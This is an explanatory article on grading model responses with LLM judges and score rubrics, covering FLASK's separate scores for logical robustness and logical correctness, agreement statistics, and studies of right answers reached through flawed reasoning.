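# Scoring model responses with rubrics and an LLM judge: logical robustness and logical correctness as separate skills

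## LLM judges, score rubrics and measures of agreement

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade another model's response. Researchers use LLM judges when a simple program can't do the grading, as with an essay or a mathematical argument that reaches the right answer but may contain errors along the way. Often they also give the judge a score rubric, a written description of what earns each score on a scale, and ask for several scores instead of one. *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023) defines separate scores for twelve skills and divides the quality of reasoning into logical correctness (is the final answer right?), logical robustness (do the steps hold in general, without contradiction?) and logical efficiency (does the reasoning avoid redundant steps?). Whether separate scores for the steps and the answer are meaningful depends on how judges work and how people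 check them.

### What a judge receives and returns

*G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) includes a typical prompt for an LLM judge, used to grade summaries of news articles. The prompt begins with an instruction to rate one summary on one metric. It then gives the criterion, "Coherence (1-5)", with a sentence or two on what a coherent summary looks like. Next is a short list of evaluation steps (read the article, find its main points, check the summary against them, assign a score), which the model wrote beforehand from the criterion. The prompt ends with the article, the summary and a form where the model fills in a score beside the word "Coherence".

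Other designs may add a reference answer, either known or model-written, to the prompt for the judge to compare with the response. They may also have the judge write an explanation, called a rationale, before it gives the score.

Liu and colleagues noticed that LLM judges nearly always give whole-number scores, and that on some tasks one score, such as 3, dominates, so many responses tie. To separate them, they averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it: score = Σ p(s) × s. If the model assigns probability 0.1 to a 2, 0.6 to a 3 and 0.3 to a 4, the score is 0.2 + 1.8 + 1.2 = 3.2. GPT-4 did not expose these probabilities, so they ran it twenty times on each item and estimated them from the answers.

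The methods above score one response at a time. A judge can also be shown two responses to the same question and asked which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of each method. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of models, from 45 per question for ten models to 190 for twenty. Scoring single responses avoids this, but it may miss small differences between two good answers, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes, since a 4 has no fixed meaning across models. Pairwise comparison only ranks the responses, which matters a good deal when judging reasoning. If both responses contain the same false step, the result is still a win or a tie, and neither reveals the step. A rubric instead ties each score to a description, so a response can be scored without comparing it to another.

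### One score, several scores or a checklist

Rubrics came to AI from education, where teachers have long used them to mark essays. In their survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) use a distinction from education to sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. The coarsest kind gives the whole response a single overall score. A finer kind gives each skill its own score. The finest breaks quality into minimal statements that the judge marks as true or false. A checklist is a set of such statements written as short requirements for one particular question.

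An invented example makes the difference plain. Suppose the question is whether n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n. A response says no, "because n = 1 gives 43, which is not prime". The conclusion is right (n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41) but 43 is prime, so the reason is false. Here is how the three formats might record this:

| Format | What the judge might return |
|---|---|
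| Overall score | 3 out of 5 |
| Score per skill | Logical correctness 5, logical robustness 1 |
| Checklist | Concludes that the formula sometimes fails: yes. Gives a value of n for which it fails: no. |

A reader who sees only the score of 3 cannot tell this response from one with sound reasoning and a mistake in the last line. The scores for each skill distinguish the two cases, if the judge scores each skill independently. The checklist leaves the judge less to weigh, but someone has to write a new one for every question. For HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria.

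Checklists need a rule for turning the judge's verdicts into a number. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) applies the usual rule to HealthBench. Each requirement carries points, which are negative if the requirement describes a fault. The judge answers yes or no to each requirement, and a program adds up the points for every yes and divides the sum by the total of the positive points. For example, if a checklist has requirements worth 5, 3 and 2 points and one fault worth −4, a response that meets the first and third requirements and commits the fault scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3.

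### From MT-Bench to training rewards

In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with GPT-4 as the judge, which made overall scores and pairwise choices popular. G-EVAL came out the same year with separate criteria for summaries and dialogue, and FLASK then extended separate scoring to instructions of any sort by choosing the relevant skills for each one. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four major conferences and found LLM judges in fewer than 1% of them before 2023 and in 46% in 2025. That figure includes judges without rubrics, so at most 46% of the 2025 papers used a judge with a rubric. Human evaluation fell from 51% of papers in 2020 to 43% in 2025. Only 16% of the 2025 papers checked their LLM judge against human ratings of the same responses.

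By 2026 rubrics were also used for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces responses, each response gets a numerical reward, and training shifts the model towards responses with high rewards. A program can assign the reward if it can check the answer, and a judge with a rubric can do so otherwise. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the standard formula, r = Σ wₖ × sₖ, where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run of this kind, on 402 prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each. The number of validation responses that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30 of 81, though the average score on the training prompts peaked in the third pass through the data and then declined.

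However, summing the yes/no answers loses information. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that responses with quite different patterns of yes and no can earn the same reward. The judge's mistakes also do more harm when its scores are used for training than when they are only reported in a table, because training can reinforce false steps that the judge misses.

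### How to measure agreement

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its grades with those human raters give the same responses. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of choices between two responses, about as often as people agreed with each other. Percentage agreement suits a scale from 1 to 5 less well than it suits these choices, because it is unclear whether a 4 against a 5 should count as a disagreement.

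For scales, researchers mostly report correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. With x for the human scores, y for the judge's and a bar for the average, the formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²).

Spearman correlation, written ρ, is Pearson correlation calculated on ranks instead of scores, so it measures only how closely the human and the judge agree on the order of the responses. Suppose human raters give four responses 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 and 5.0. Spearman is 1 because the order is identical, but Pearson is about 0.88 because the judge's scores for the three weaker responses are so close together. On news summaries, G-EVAL with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, which was well above earlier automatic methods but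 still far from the value of 1 that identical ordering would give.

Neither correlation notices a judge that is uniformly too generous. If the judge gives 2, 3, 4 and 5 where the humans gave 1, 2, 3 and 4, both correlations are a perfect 1, and yet the two never agree on a single score. Krippendorff's alpha does register this. It is defined by disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

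The disagreement expected by chance comes from pooling all the scores and pairing them at random. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For the generous judge, with disagreement measured by squared differences, the observed disagreement is 1 and the expected disagreement is 24/7, so alpha is about 0.71. Alpha also works with more than two raters and with missing scores, which is useful when ten people have each graded only part of a collection.

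For yes-or-no verdicts from two raters the common measure is Cohen's kappa, which likewise corrects for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and Pₑ the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction can be drastic. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, work through a set of counts that fits the present subject well if one rater is a human and the other an LLM judge, and the question is whether a response's reasoning is sound:

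| | Judge: yes | Judge: no |
|---|---|---|
| Human: yes | 80 | 10 |
| Human: no | 5 | 5 |

The human and the judge agree on 85 of 100 responses. The human said yes to 90% and the judge to 85%, so by chance both would say yes in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases and no in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. The agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is therefore 0.78, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.32. With more even counts (40 and 45 agreements, 9 and 6 disagreements), the raters still agree on 85% of responses, but kappa is 0.70.

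Statisticians argue over whether this is a defect. Shankar and Bangdiwala treat it as a paradox and recommend another index, which comes to 0.82 for the lopsided table. For grading reasoning, though, the low kappa seems more useful. A judge that answered yes every time would agree with this human on 90 responses, five more than the judge in the table, but its kappa would be 0. The judge in the table caught five of the ten responses in which the human found a flaw. If the purpose is to find flawed reasoning, those ten responses matter most, and the 85% agreement rate does not show how many of them the judge missed.

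Kappa depends on the balance of verdicts as well as on how often raters agree. In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) report that two veterinary examiners agreed on the left eyes of 60 dogs in 88% of cases, with a kappa of 0.18. When they rebalanced the data and kept agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the share of yes verdicts is similar in both. The labels often attached to kappa values also call for some caution, because 0.18 counts as "slight" agreement on one published scale and "poor" on others, and Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary".

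### Reliability and validity

A judge is reliable if it gives the same score when it grades the same response again, and valid if the score measures the quality it is named after. A judge can be reliable without being valid, just as a bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms gives the same reading every time but doesn't measure weight.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims and checked whether the verdicts changed. Some edits changed only the wording or tone, so a good judge should keep its verdict. Others changed how much was claimed, for instance by turning "in this basin" into "in all basins", so the verdict should change. Human annotators, not a model, decided which edits made a claim bolder. With the judges set to comparable levels of stability, verdicts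 stayed the same after 94.5% of the edits to wording or tone, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits to how much was claimed.

Even a judge's high agreement with people could come partly from surface cues that predict their votes, rather than from recognizing quality. The same researchers built simple predictors that used only the surface form of a text, and these reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

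That study was about overclaiming, so the 31.9% is not direct evidence about logic, but the same design can be used to test logic scores. Rewording a sound solution should leave both scores unchanged. Breaking one step without changing the final answer should lower a valid score for logical robustness but not the score for logical correctness.

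## What logical robustness and logical correctness mean, and why they are scored separately

Breaking one step of a solution while keeping its final answer tests a judge only if logical robustness and logical correctness measure different things. FLASK (Ye et al.) defines both, grouping three skills under "Logical Thinking" and phrasing each as a question for the grader. Human raters and the LLM judge used the same wording.

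### Definitions and levels

A response scores well on logical robustness if the steps in its reasoning would apply generally and contain no contradictions. In mathematics and programming, the reasoning must also handle edge cases, which are unusual inputs such as an empty list or a denominator of zero, and have no counterexamples. Ye and colleagues give the example of a cake recipe, whose steps should be consistent and in the right order.

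Logical correctness is whether the final answer is right, and it applies only to questions with a determinate answer. For example, a model asked for the sum of 2 and 3 should answer 5. Logical efficiency is whether the reasoning avoids redundant steps. A program should also have reasonable time complexity, meaning its running time shouldn't grow needlessly fast as the input gets longer. A model that sorts a list with an overly elaborate algorithm loses marks for efficiency even if the list comes out sorted.

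These definitions don't fit every question. "What is 2 + 3?" has almost no steps to grade, and a cake recipe has no single right answer. Both scores apply when a question takes several steps and has one right answer, as most math benchmark problems do. Proofs are an awkward case because the steps are the whole answer.

For each skill Ye and colleagues also wrote a description of every score from 1 to 5. In paraphrase, the two that matter most here are:

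| Score | Logical robustness | Logical correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing in the logic hangs together | The answer is entirely wrong, with no sound reasoning behind it |
| 2 | Major contradictions or errors | Serious errors that undermine the answer |
| 3 | Some contradictions or errors, but nothing significant | Inaccuracies that would take a lot of work to fix |
| 4 | Sound logic that overlooks some edge cases | Small, easily fixed errors with little effect on the whole |
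| 5 | Flawless logic that covers every edge case | A fully accurate and sound answer |

The levels for logical efficiency run from reasoning that needs complete reorganization to reasoning that needs no change at all.

The robustness scale measures two different things. Levels up to 3 rank how bad the errors are, while levels from 4 up rank how well the reasoning covers unusual cases. Read literally, the scale gives a 4 to a response whose only fault is a missed edge case, even if that case was the only hard part of the problem. The correctness scale ranks how much correction an answer needs, which suits a program or a long calculation better than a single number. For example, the middle levels are of little use when the correct answer to a problem is 3 and the response gives 2.

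### One equation, two ways to go wrong

Ye and colleagues object to a single overall score because it doesn't show which part of a response failed, as in the earlier example about prime numbers. In a second invented example, one response reaches the right answer to the equation √(x + 6) = x through bad reasoning, while another uses a mostly sound method but gets the wrong answer.

Squaring both sides gives x + 6 = x², or x² − x − 6 = 0. This factors as (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so the candidates are 3 and −2. Squaring can introduce false candidates, because a number and its negative have the same square, so each candidate needs checking in the original equation. For 3, the left side is √9 = 3, which works. For −2, the left side is √4 = 2, which is not −2. The only solution is 3.

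Here are two responses:

- **Response A.** "Squaring gives x² − x − 6 = 0, so x is 3 or −2. A negative number can never solve an equation with a square root in it, so the answer is 3."
- **Response B.** "A square root is never negative, so x ≥ 0. Squaring gives x² − x − 6 = 0, which factors as (x − 2)(x + 3) = 0. That leaves 2 and −3, and −3 breaks the condition, so the answer is 2."

The rule in response A is false, as changing one sign in the equation shows. Squaring √(x + 6) = −x gives the same quadratic and the same two candidates, but now −2 is the solution and 3 is the false one. Anyone who applied the rule would discard the right answer and keep the wrong one. Response B rejects negative candidates for the right reason, which is that x equals a square root. The same reasoning applied to the altered equation gives x ≤ 0, which leaves −2. Response B's mistake is in the factoring, since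 (x − 2)(x + 3) expands to x² + x − 6, which has the wrong sign on the middle term.

On the two rubrics, reasonable scores would be:

| | Logical correctness | Logical robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 5 (the answer is 3) | 2 (a false rule decides between the candidates) |
| Response B | 1 or 2 (the answer is 2) | 3 (a sound method with one wrong step) |

Both responses could get an overall score of 3, though they need quite different corrections. Substituting 2 into the original equation would show the slip in response B, but the same check on response A would confirm its answer and leave its false rule uncorrected.

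The difference matters even more in training. A reward based only on the final answer gives response A full credit and response B none, though response B has the better method. Training would also keep rewarding the false rule as long as the problems had x by itself on the right-hand side.

Ye and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small open model, on shared chatbot conversations and had GPT-4 grade it after each pass through the data. Logical correctness kept rising and improved more than any other skill, but logical robustness fell after the first pass. This result depends on how well GPT-4 can distinguish the two skills.

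### A program that starts from zero

The split is harder to apply to code. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the response is this:

```
def maximum(numbers):
    largest = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > largest:
            largest = n
    return largest
```

For the list 3, 9, 4 the function returns 9, as it should. For −5, −2, −9 it returns 0, which isn't even in the list, because none of the numbers ever exceeds the starting value. Starting from the first number in the list instead of 0 would fix this. (The repaired function would then crash on an empty list, which is another edge case.)

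A 4 fits the rubric for logical robustness, since the logic is sound apart from an edge case. Logical correctness depends on the final answer, which here is the function itself. It needs a one-line repair, so a 4 is reasonable there too, although a grader who ran it on a list of negative numbers and got a wrong result could argue for a 2. The task also matters, because the starting value does no harm if the list holds exam marks, which are never negative.

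A function is a general procedure, so if it doesn't work in general, it is also incorrect. Scoring it for both robustness and correctness counts that defect twice, unless the response includes an explanation that the grader can score separately from the code. In the equation example, a grader can separate the answer, 3, from the argument for it, and could replace the bad argument with a good one without changing the answer.

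### Where the rubrics overlap

Response B shows an overlap between the two skills that rewording can't remove. Valid steps from true starting points can't lead to a false answer, so a wrong answer nearly always means that some step was wrong too (the exceptions are cases such as misreading the question or miscopying the last line). A response with low correctness therefore tends to have low robustness as well, but low robustness doesn't imply low correctness, as response A shows. Even a perfect grader's scores for the two skills would tend to be correlated, and any test of whether judges distinguish the skills has to allow for that.

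The wording of the rubrics creates other overlaps. The top level for correctness requires an answer that is accurate "and sound". If "sound" refers to the answer, response A gets a 5, but if it refers to the argument, response A loses marks on correctness as well for its false rule. The bottom level describes a completely wrong answer that lacks sound reasoning, so it only half fits response B, whose answer is wrong but whose reasoning is mostly good. In the grading prompt, Ye and colleagues ask for "orthogonal" scores, meaning that one skill should not affect the score for another. But their example is about readability, and the instruction can't help a grader when the correctness rubric itself mentions reasoning.

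Neither rubric clearly covers missing justification. FLASK defines robustness by generality and by the absence of contradictions and counterexamples, and a true claim without a proof can meet all of these criteria. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) includes several right answers that lack justification. In one, Llama-3.1-70B answered a competition problem with no intermediate calculation. In another, a model assumed three values of an unknown function without explaining why, then calculated the answer from them. The paper also lists plainer faults, such as a wrong decimal for a sum of cube roots, which fit the robustness rubric easily. An unexplained jump is harder to classify because the grader has no false statement to point to.

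### How later rubrics draw the line

Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, made the same division more sharply. To find out whether judges are too lenient toward models that share their mistakes, they had judges grade answers to multiple-choice questions. Under the rubric, judges ignore the explanation when scoring correctness, giving 1 if the model chose the right option and 0 otherwise. They score reasoning quality separately, from 0 for no meaningful reasoning to 5 for reasoning that is fully correct, clear and well supported.

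Their rubric also has rules for mixed cases. A right answer with poor reasoning can get a low reasoning score, and a wrong answer can get a moderate one if its logic is mostly good apart from a critical mistake. If the equation above were a multiple-choice question, response A would get 1 for correctness and perhaps 2 for reasoning, and response B would get 0 and perhaps 3. With separate scores, graders don't have to agree on what "sound" refers to.

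This clarity comes with drawbacks. The top reasoning score also requires that the response contain no unnecessary steps, so the scale combines robustness and efficiency, which FLASK scores separately. Scoring the chosen option works only when there are options to choose from, so it can't be used for the function that starts from zero. The prompt also contains no answer key, so the judge has to work out the right option itself before awarding the 1 or the 0.

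*Play Favorites* (2025), which measures how much judges favour their own responses, keeps FLASK's names for the two skills but redefines robustness. Its robustness prompt tells the judge to look for contradictions, gaps and errors in the argument, to assess soundness "given the premises", and to "evaluate the reasoning process, not the accuracy of claims."

Response A could do rather well under this prompt. If negative numbers could never solve equations with square roots, −2 would not be a solution, so the inference is valid and only the premise is false. Under FLASK's definition, the false premise counts against robustness because the equation √(x + 6) = −x is a counterexample to it. Kuai and colleagues would count it too, since their rubric penalizes invalid assumptions. Under *Play Favorites*, the premise could go unpenalized in both scores because it concerns mathematics and the final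 answer is right. Two studies can therefore both report "logical robustness" and disagree about the same response without either judge making a mistake.

### How often the answer and the reasoning come apart

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Right Is Not Enough* that responses like Response A are common. They collected full solutions to 146 competition problems with definite answers from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training had rewarded right final answers. The models got 117 of the 146 right, but only 58 of those 117 solutions, or 49.6%, had sound reasoning.

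| Source of the problems | Problems | Right answers | Sound reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 53.8% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0% |
| OpenMathReasoning, a training set built from forum problems | 56 | 52 | 57.7% |

(The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of forum solutions with flaws. The detailed results give it as the share of right answers with sound reasoning, which fits the counts.)

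The standard behind these figures is strict. A solution is sound only if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. As a formula, with V equal to 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one, the verdict on a solution of n steps is

V(s₁) × V(s₂) × … × V(sₙ),

so a single 0 makes the whole product 0. Graduate students in mathematics with competition experience did the grading with reference solutions at hand, and a different expert carried out each of three rounds of review.

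Under a rule of this kind, long solutions are more likely to fail than short ones. If every step had an independent 95% chance of being valid, a five-step solution, about the average in this collection, would pass 77% of the time, and a thirteen-step solution, the longest, would pass 51% of the time.

The rule also treats very different faults alike. In one problem, an intelligence station uses four passwords, A, B, C and D, and each week picks at random from the three it didn't use the week before. If it uses A in week 1, what is the probability that it uses A in week 7? The model reasoned that A can't come up two weeks running and has a one-in-three chance after any other password, so each week's probability is (1 − p)/3, where p is the previous week's. Starting from 1, this gives 0, 1/3, 2/9, 7/27, 20/81 and finally 61/243, which is correct. The model then checked the result using a general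 formula with a wrong sign, made a second sign error that cancelled the first, and got 61/243 again. Guo and colleagues describe the derivation as doubly flawed, but the model had already reached the answer by a valid calculation before it used the faulty formula.

In another case, the task was to evaluate an expression involving a triangle ABC. The model placed the corner C on the line that bisects the angle at A, which is impossible in a real triangle. It got 5(x − 3)/(x − 5), where x is the length of the side AC, and declared this equal to 3. The right answer is 3, but the solution doesn't support it, because the model's expression changes with x and equals 7 when x is 10.

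Guo and colleagues classify the errors in both solutions as calculation errors, and both solutions count as unsound. On FLASK's five-level scale, the password solution, where the error made no difference, would get something like a 3, and the triangle solution would get a 1 or 2.

Harmless errors like the one in the password solution appear to be common. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced how steps depend on each other in the long working that reasoning models write before they answer, and found that most wrong steps were never used to derive the final answer. Such working contains many abandoned attempts, so the result may not carry over to finished solutions. Still, it means that counting wrong steps is a poor way to tell whether the answer depends on them.

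None of the 13 correct answers to International Mathematical Olympiad problems had sound reasoning. Problems at this level often have a short answer that a few small cases suggest, and the hard part is proving that nothing else works. Guessing was the second most common fault across the whole collection, at 34.1% of flawed solutions, behind logical fallacies at 59.8%. In one example from a forum, the task was to find every whole number n, from 0 upwards, for which (2ⁿ − 1)(3ⁿ − 1) is a perfect square. The model tried n from 0 to 6, looked at a few larger cases, and concluded that only 0 works. That is true, but the method is unreliable, because with n² + n + 41, the formula from the earlier example, it would find a prime for every n up to 39 and miss the failure at 40.

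Thirteen answers is a small sample, however. If a fifth of right answers at this level had sound reasoning, a sample of 13 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*. They gave 14 models 150 problems that depend more on handling several constraints at once than on calculation. Of the 996 correct answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less out of 10 for reasoning. The researchers call these "lucky guesses".

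Their standard has little in common with the every-step rule. For each problem, people wrote a short list of the intermediate claims that a solution needs, usually around five. An LLM judge, Gemini-3-Pro, compared the response with this list and marked each step as valid or invalid. The score is then

10 × (valid steps / all steps) − length penalty − early-error penalty,

with a minimum of 0. The length penalty takes off up to 3 points when a response has more or fewer steps than the reference. The early-error penalty takes off up to 5 points, with the full 5 for an error in the very first step and less for later ones.

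Suppose the reference and a response each have five steps, and one of the response's steps is invalid. The response starts from 8 points. Its score falls to 3 if the invalid step comes first, and it counts as a lucky guess even though the other four steps are valid, but its score stays above 3 if the invalid step comes last, and it is not labeled a lucky guess. It would fail in both cases under the rule of Guo and colleagues. A flawless response with eight steps loses 3 points for length alone, a fault that FLASK would score under logical efficiency.

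A flawless response can't score below 7, so each of the 66 must contain at least one invalid step. The every-step rule would fail all of them, along with every other right answer in which the judge found an invalid step. The difference in standards contributes strongly to the gap between 50.4% and 6.6%, but it isn't the only cause, because the two studies also used different problems and models.

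The two standards also differ in who applies them. Zheng, Zhai and colleagues chose Gemini-3-Pro as the judge because its scores agreed best with those of three human annotators (Pearson correlation 0.64). That correlation is moderate, and it doesn't measure agreement on reasoning alone, because three of the annotators' ten points were for a correct final answer.

The result in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) also depends on a score cut-off: reasoning counts as flawed if it scores below 0.8. Across 10,734 responses from three small models, between 50% and 69% of right answers had flawed reasoning, depending on the model. The rate was highest on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and lower on school mathematics. Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest rate despite being relatively strong, possibly because it wrote longer explanations with more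 room for error.

Stronger models seem to reach right answers through faulty derivations less often, but they still do it. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a test of leading 2025 models on 32 questions that a weaker model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound derivation. The derivation was faulty in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers, 8 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 27, 11 of Claude-4-Sonnet's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers picked the questions because they invite this failure, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use.

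## How a response is scored, step by step

In FLASK, GPT-4 labels every question with the relevant skills, subject and difficulty, and later grades each model's response on those skills only. Ye and colleagues took the questions from existing datasets, including exam questions, programming exercises and general chatbot requests. Four collections of general requests supply 724 questions, more than 40% of the total, while each single-task dataset supplies at most 20.

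The total number of questions is unclear. Ye and colleagues report 1,740 from 122 datasets in the main text but 1,700 from 120 in an appendix, and their counts by difficulty also add to 1,700. They count 170 questions at the hardest level, but the hard subset, which they describe as the questions at that level, has only 89.

### Labelling the question

Ye and colleagues include sample problems in their labelling prompts, and one of them makes a convenient example to follow through the whole process. Three positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

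(a + b + c)³ − a³ − b³ − c³ = 150.

We can find a + b + c by factoring the left side into 3(a + b)(b + c)(c + a), which shows that the three sums in brackets multiply to 50. Each sum is at least 2 because the numbers are positive integers, so the sums must be 2, 5 and 5. Adding them counts each number twice, so a + b + c is half of 12, which is 6.

GPT-4 labels a question like this with the three skills that matter most, based on the question, the reference answer and a description of each of the twelve skills. Here the three logic skills are the obvious choice. The other nine are factuality, commonsense understanding, comprehension, insightfulness, completeness, metacognition (awareness of one's own limits), conciseness, readability and harmlessness.

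At first, Ye and colleagues let GPT-4 assign any number of skills to a question. It assigned readability and comprehension to most questions, since clarity and relevance improve almost any response. Limiting it to three skills per question stopped this. They also found that GPT-4's choices depended on a skill's position in the list, so they shuffled the list for every question.

Using a fixed number of skills also has drawbacks. "What is 2 + 3?" is scored on three skills although it hardly needs more than one, while a long programming task that calls for four has one left out. If that skill is logical robustness, bad reasoning in the response doesn't lower the robustness average.

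GPT-4 also assigns the question to one of ten domains, such as math, coding or history, and to a difficulty level from 1 to 5 based on how much specialist knowledge it needs. The problem above is the sample for level 3, "formal education knowledge", while the level 5 sample asks for a proof about Fourier series. Ranking by specialist knowledge can put questions in a surprising order. The level 4 sample, supposedly suited to people who majored in the subject, asks how many angles below 990° have a sine of −0.31. That is a routine exercise for anyone who has learned trigonometry, and the level 3 problem arguably takes more ingenuity.

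Ten students at KAIST, a South Korean university, checked the labels on 200 questions, with three students per question. They accepted 95.22% of the skill labels and 81.32% of the domain labels. They also rated each question's difficulty, and their ratings correlated with GPT-4's (Pearson correlation of 0.774). They agreed only moderately with each other about difficulty (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.540).

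The 95.22% is less impressive than it sounds because the students only marked which of GPT-4's chosen skills the question didn't need. That catches irrelevant skills, but not a more important skill that GPT-4 left out. A stricter check would have had the students pick three skills themselves before seeing GPT-4's choice.

### Grading the response

For the second job, GPT-4 receives a single prompt with the rubrics for the three chosen skills, the question, the reference answer and one model's response. It must comment on all three skills before scoring any of them, then return a score from 1 to 5 for each in a machine-readable format. Because all three scores come from the same reply, one can influence another, despite an instruction to keep them independent.

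Suppose a model answers the problem above like this: "The left side is 3(a + b)(b + c)(c + a), so the three sums multiply to 50. Since 50 = 2 × 5 × 5, the sums are 2, 5 and 5, and a + b + c = 6."

The answer is right, but the response doesn't explain why the sums couldn't be 1, 5 and 10, which also multiply to 50. Those sums would make the three numbers −2, 3 and 7, which do satisfy the equation and add up to 8. Only the condition that the numbers are positive rules them out, and the response never uses it. A careful judge might return:

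| Skill | Rationale | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Logical robustness | Ignores other ways to factor 50, such as 1 × 5 × 10 | 4 |
| Logical correctness | The final answer, 6, matches the reference | 5 |
| Logical efficiency | No redundant steps | 5 |

A reference answer of just "6" is enough to score correctness, but it doesn't help the judge find the missing case. Some of FLASK's reference answers are fewer than five words long, so for those questions the judge has to assess robustness from its own understanding of the mathematics.

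### From scores to averages

A program then averages the scores. Ye and colleagues describe this step in words, and as a formula it is

S(k) = (1 / n) × Σ s(k, q),

where s(k, q) is the score for skill k on question q, and the sum covers only the n questions that carry the label for skill k. A model's average for logical robustness and its average for logical correctness therefore come from different sets of questions, although the sets may overlap.

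This makes it risky to compare the two averages. In the following invented example, a model answers six questions:

| Question | Logical robustness | Logical correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Solve an equation | 3 | 4 |
| Predict a program's output | 2 | 3 |
| Plan a house move | 5 | no label |
| Explain how to bake a cake | 5 | no label |
| Unscramble a word | no label | 2 |
| Find a checkmate in one move | no label | 1 |
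| **Average** | **3.75** | **2.5** |

On the two questions that have both scores, the model averages 2.5 for robustness and 3.5 for correctness. The bottom row makes it seem to reason better than it answers because two easy planning tasks raise the robustness average and two puzzles lower the correctness average.

The same doubt applies to FLASK's published results. Vicuna-13B, a small open model, averaged 2.26 for robustness and 2.57 for correctness on the full set, and 2.15 and 1.22 on the hard subset. Nine of the 89 hard questions ask for a checkmate in one move, which has a definite answer and calls for little written reasoning. The two averages may therefore reflect different kinds of question, so they don't establish that hard questions made Vicuna's answers much worse but barely affected its reasoning.

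The published averages give a hint of how different the two sets of questions are. Ye and colleagues report robustness averages for eight models on the hard subset, and each one equals a whole number divided by 13, rounded to two decimals. Seven of the eight correctness averages fit division by 27 in the same way. If robustness was scored on 13 questions and correctness on 27, at least 14 of the correctness questions had no robustness score. With 13 questions, a one-point change on a single question would move a model's robustness average by about 0.08.

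Comparing two models on the same skill is safer, because both answered the same questions. To compare the two skills within one model, a researcher could average scores over only the questions labeled with both. Ye and colleagues released GPT-4's scores for a range of models along with the code, so this wouldn't require new grading.

### What the reference, the rationale and the rubric add

Ye and colleagues removed parts of the grading prompt one at a time to find out which ones matter. They compared GPT-4's scores with the ten students' scores for four models' responses to the 200 questions.

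| Grading prompt | Spearman correlation with human raters | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.680 | |
| Without the rubric | 0.646 | −0.034 |
| Without the rationale | 0.634 | −0.046 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.516 | −0.164 |

The reference answer matters most by a wide margin, probably because without one the judge has to solve the problem before it can grade the response, which is much harder than comparing the response with a known answer. In 2023, GPT-4 often couldn't solve the problem, and on the hard subset it gave its own responses an average of only 3.00 for logical correctness.

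However, part of the effect may arise because the students also had the reference answer. When GPT-4 had it too, both were comparing responses with the same text, which would raise their agreement even where that text was wrong. A reference that is only a number should help with correctness far more than with robustness, but the test can't confirm this because its correlations pool all the skills.

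Whether the criteria or the reference answer matters more can depend on the questions and rubrics. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a similar test on BiGGen-Bench, a collection of varied tasks, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 among the judges. Removing either the criteria or the reference answer lowered the correlation with human ratings, but removing the criteria lowered it more. BiGGen-Bench's criteria are written for each question, so they may contain much of what a FLASK judge can learn only from the reference answer.

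In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), references also raised the average agreement between pairs of judges, among 11 open models, from 76.61% to 81.37%. The gain was smallest, about 2 points, on questions designed to mislead judges with attractive but worse responses. Using five references instead of one raised average accuracy only from 81.4% to 82.3%.

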